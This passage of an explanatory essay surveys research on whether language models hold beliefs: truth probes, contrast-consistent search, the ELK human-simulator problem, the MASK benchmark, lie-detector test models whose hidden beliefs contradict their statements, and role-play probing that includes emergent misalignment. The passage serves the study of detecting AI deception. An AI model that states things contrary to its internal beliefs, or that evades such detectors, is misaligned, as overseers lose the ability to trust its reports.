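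The story shows that a text predictor benefits from separating facts from some characters' beliefs. It doesn't show that the predictor can learn facts nobody knows, because the father and the narrator both know about the cookies. A table of measurements would be a better example because its numbers depend on the world rather than on anyone's opinion. A model that predicts them well may therefore have learned something nobody had written down.

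The commenter accepted much of this, conceding that "average" had been the wrong word and that a large enough model could discover something no person had noticed if this helped it predict text. The commenter still doubted whether a model stores facts about the world in a recognizably different way from, say, Catholic theology or vampire lore, which also help it predict text. Experiments can investigate this. In the "Bob" models of Mallen and colleagues, the middle layers usually held the correct answer before the output went wrong, which fits the commenter's guess about the order of computation. But the truth and widespread opinion agreed on those questions, so the results don't show which of the two the middle layers held.

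The objection also doesn't touch the SmartVault, whose predictor learns from footage instead of human text.

### What a belief would have to be

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) first tested an earlier method that trains a small multilayer network on a model's activations for true and false statements. Their probes for LLaMA 30B did well on new topics. At one late layer, they classified 82 percent of scientific statements correctly without having been trained on science. But when Levinstein and Herrmann negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37 percent. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would have scored about 18 percent, so negation changed some of the probes' classifications, but far too few. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data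 raised accuracy only to 57 percent.

Contrast-consistent search did no better, scoring between 50 and 57 percent on pairs made of a statement and its negation, where 50 is the lowest possible score. It had mostly learned to detect negation, which normalization should have prevented. At the last layer, its average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for those with one.

These failures are evidence against the probes more than against the model. A different probe, or one trained on more varied data, might have found a better representation of truth, and Levinstein and Herrmann agree that more examples of negation would probably help. Their deeper worry is that researchers can train probes only on statements they can label with confidence. On such statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks".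 This is essentially the human simulator problem, including the simulator's advantage when some labels are wrong, although they present it as a problem of generalization.

They also argue that an accurate probe may fail to report the model's beliefs. Imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are the opposite of what the uncle believes and acts on when he buys shares. In the same way, a probe trained on correct labels can turn a model's consistent mistakes into right answers.

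To rule this out, Levinstein and Herrmann take up three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. For a pattern of activations to represent a property, it must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The first condition corresponds to decodability and the second to the causal tests. The third is useful because a reporter of beliefs should be wrong when the model is wrong. The direct translator meets this condition, since it repeats the predictor's mistakes. A probe that corrected them would be more useful to the owner but would no longer report what the predictor believed.

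Levinstein and Herrmann do not conclude from any of this that language models lack beliefs. Some critics argue that a system trained only to predict the next word can't be sensitive to truth, and that it contains knowledge only as an encyclopedia does. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that these critics confuse what a system outputs with how it produces the output. Tracking the truth may help a model predict words, as it helps with many other goals, but whether a given model does so is an empirical question.

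Other researchers have looked for beliefs in what models say. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) attributes a belief to a model when it answers several related questions consistently, and larger models pass this check more often. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and test whether it predicts the model's answers to new prompts. They find that it does for highly capable models, so describing these models as having beliefs is useful. But a model that consistently played the role of a mistaken person could pass both tests.

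Researchers also need to verify a model's beliefs before they can use it to test a lie detector. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that models built for such tests often don't hold beliefs that contradict what they say, which makes earlier results hard to interpret. It offers 13 replacement models whose written reasoning reveals their hidden beliefs. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models. A judge that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the models had been selected for beliefs that show up there.

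### Do role-playing models believe their lines?

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether role-playing changes anything in a model besides its words, such as when a model playing Darwin asserts that light travels through an invisible aether. They used ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

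They induced the characters in several ways. The lightest were a description in the prompt and a series of biographical questions and answers. They also fine-tuned models on 300 answers in character. A deeper method, Open Character Training, trained models on a written account of the character's outlook and then on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, which behave badly in many areas after training on narrow bad data, such as harmful medical advice.

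Linear probes trained on 800 true and 800 false statements measured how true each claim appeared to be inside the model. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the average false statement in the probe's data scored 0 and the average true one scored 1:

scaled score = (score − average for false) / (average for true − average for false)

They also tested behaviour by writing a false claim into the model's side of the conversation, objecting that many experts disagree, and recording how often the model defended the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B.

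| Training | Rise in the scaled score of false claims | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The scores aren't perfectly comparable. The figure for emergent misalignment covers only the kind of claims whose scores rose the most, such as denials of historical atrocities. The figure for Open Character Training comes from an earlier layer and appears to be measured relative to the false claims the character would have rejected.

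Still, fine-tuning differed greatly from the other two methods. The fine-tuned models identified themselves as the character 98 percent of the time but usually withdrew the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in the role. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes what a model says much more than what it represents as true, while deeper training can begin to change both.

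Probe scores also correlated with the models' behaviour on individual claims, but only weakly. The fine-tuned models defended about 7 percent of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average, and 27 percent of those one standard deviation above.

Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for these measurements and don't claim that models literally have beliefs. They warn that the probes may track how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text. One of their own results supports this concern. Fine-tuning raised the average scaled score of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, so these beliefs must have averaged about 0.38 before the model was trained to play any character. Since ordinary false statements average 0, the probe seems to respond partly to plausibility, or to how often people have made a claim.

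The researchers found that the direction separating what a character would believe from what the character would reject was almost perpendicular to the probe's direction (cosine −0.003). This is good evidence that the probe wasn't simply reading the character's opinion. But informed people today reject all of the characters' false beliefs, so a probe that read the modern consensus would have given much the same results as one that read the truth. To tell these two apart, researchers would need claims that a model can work out to be true but that most informed people reject.
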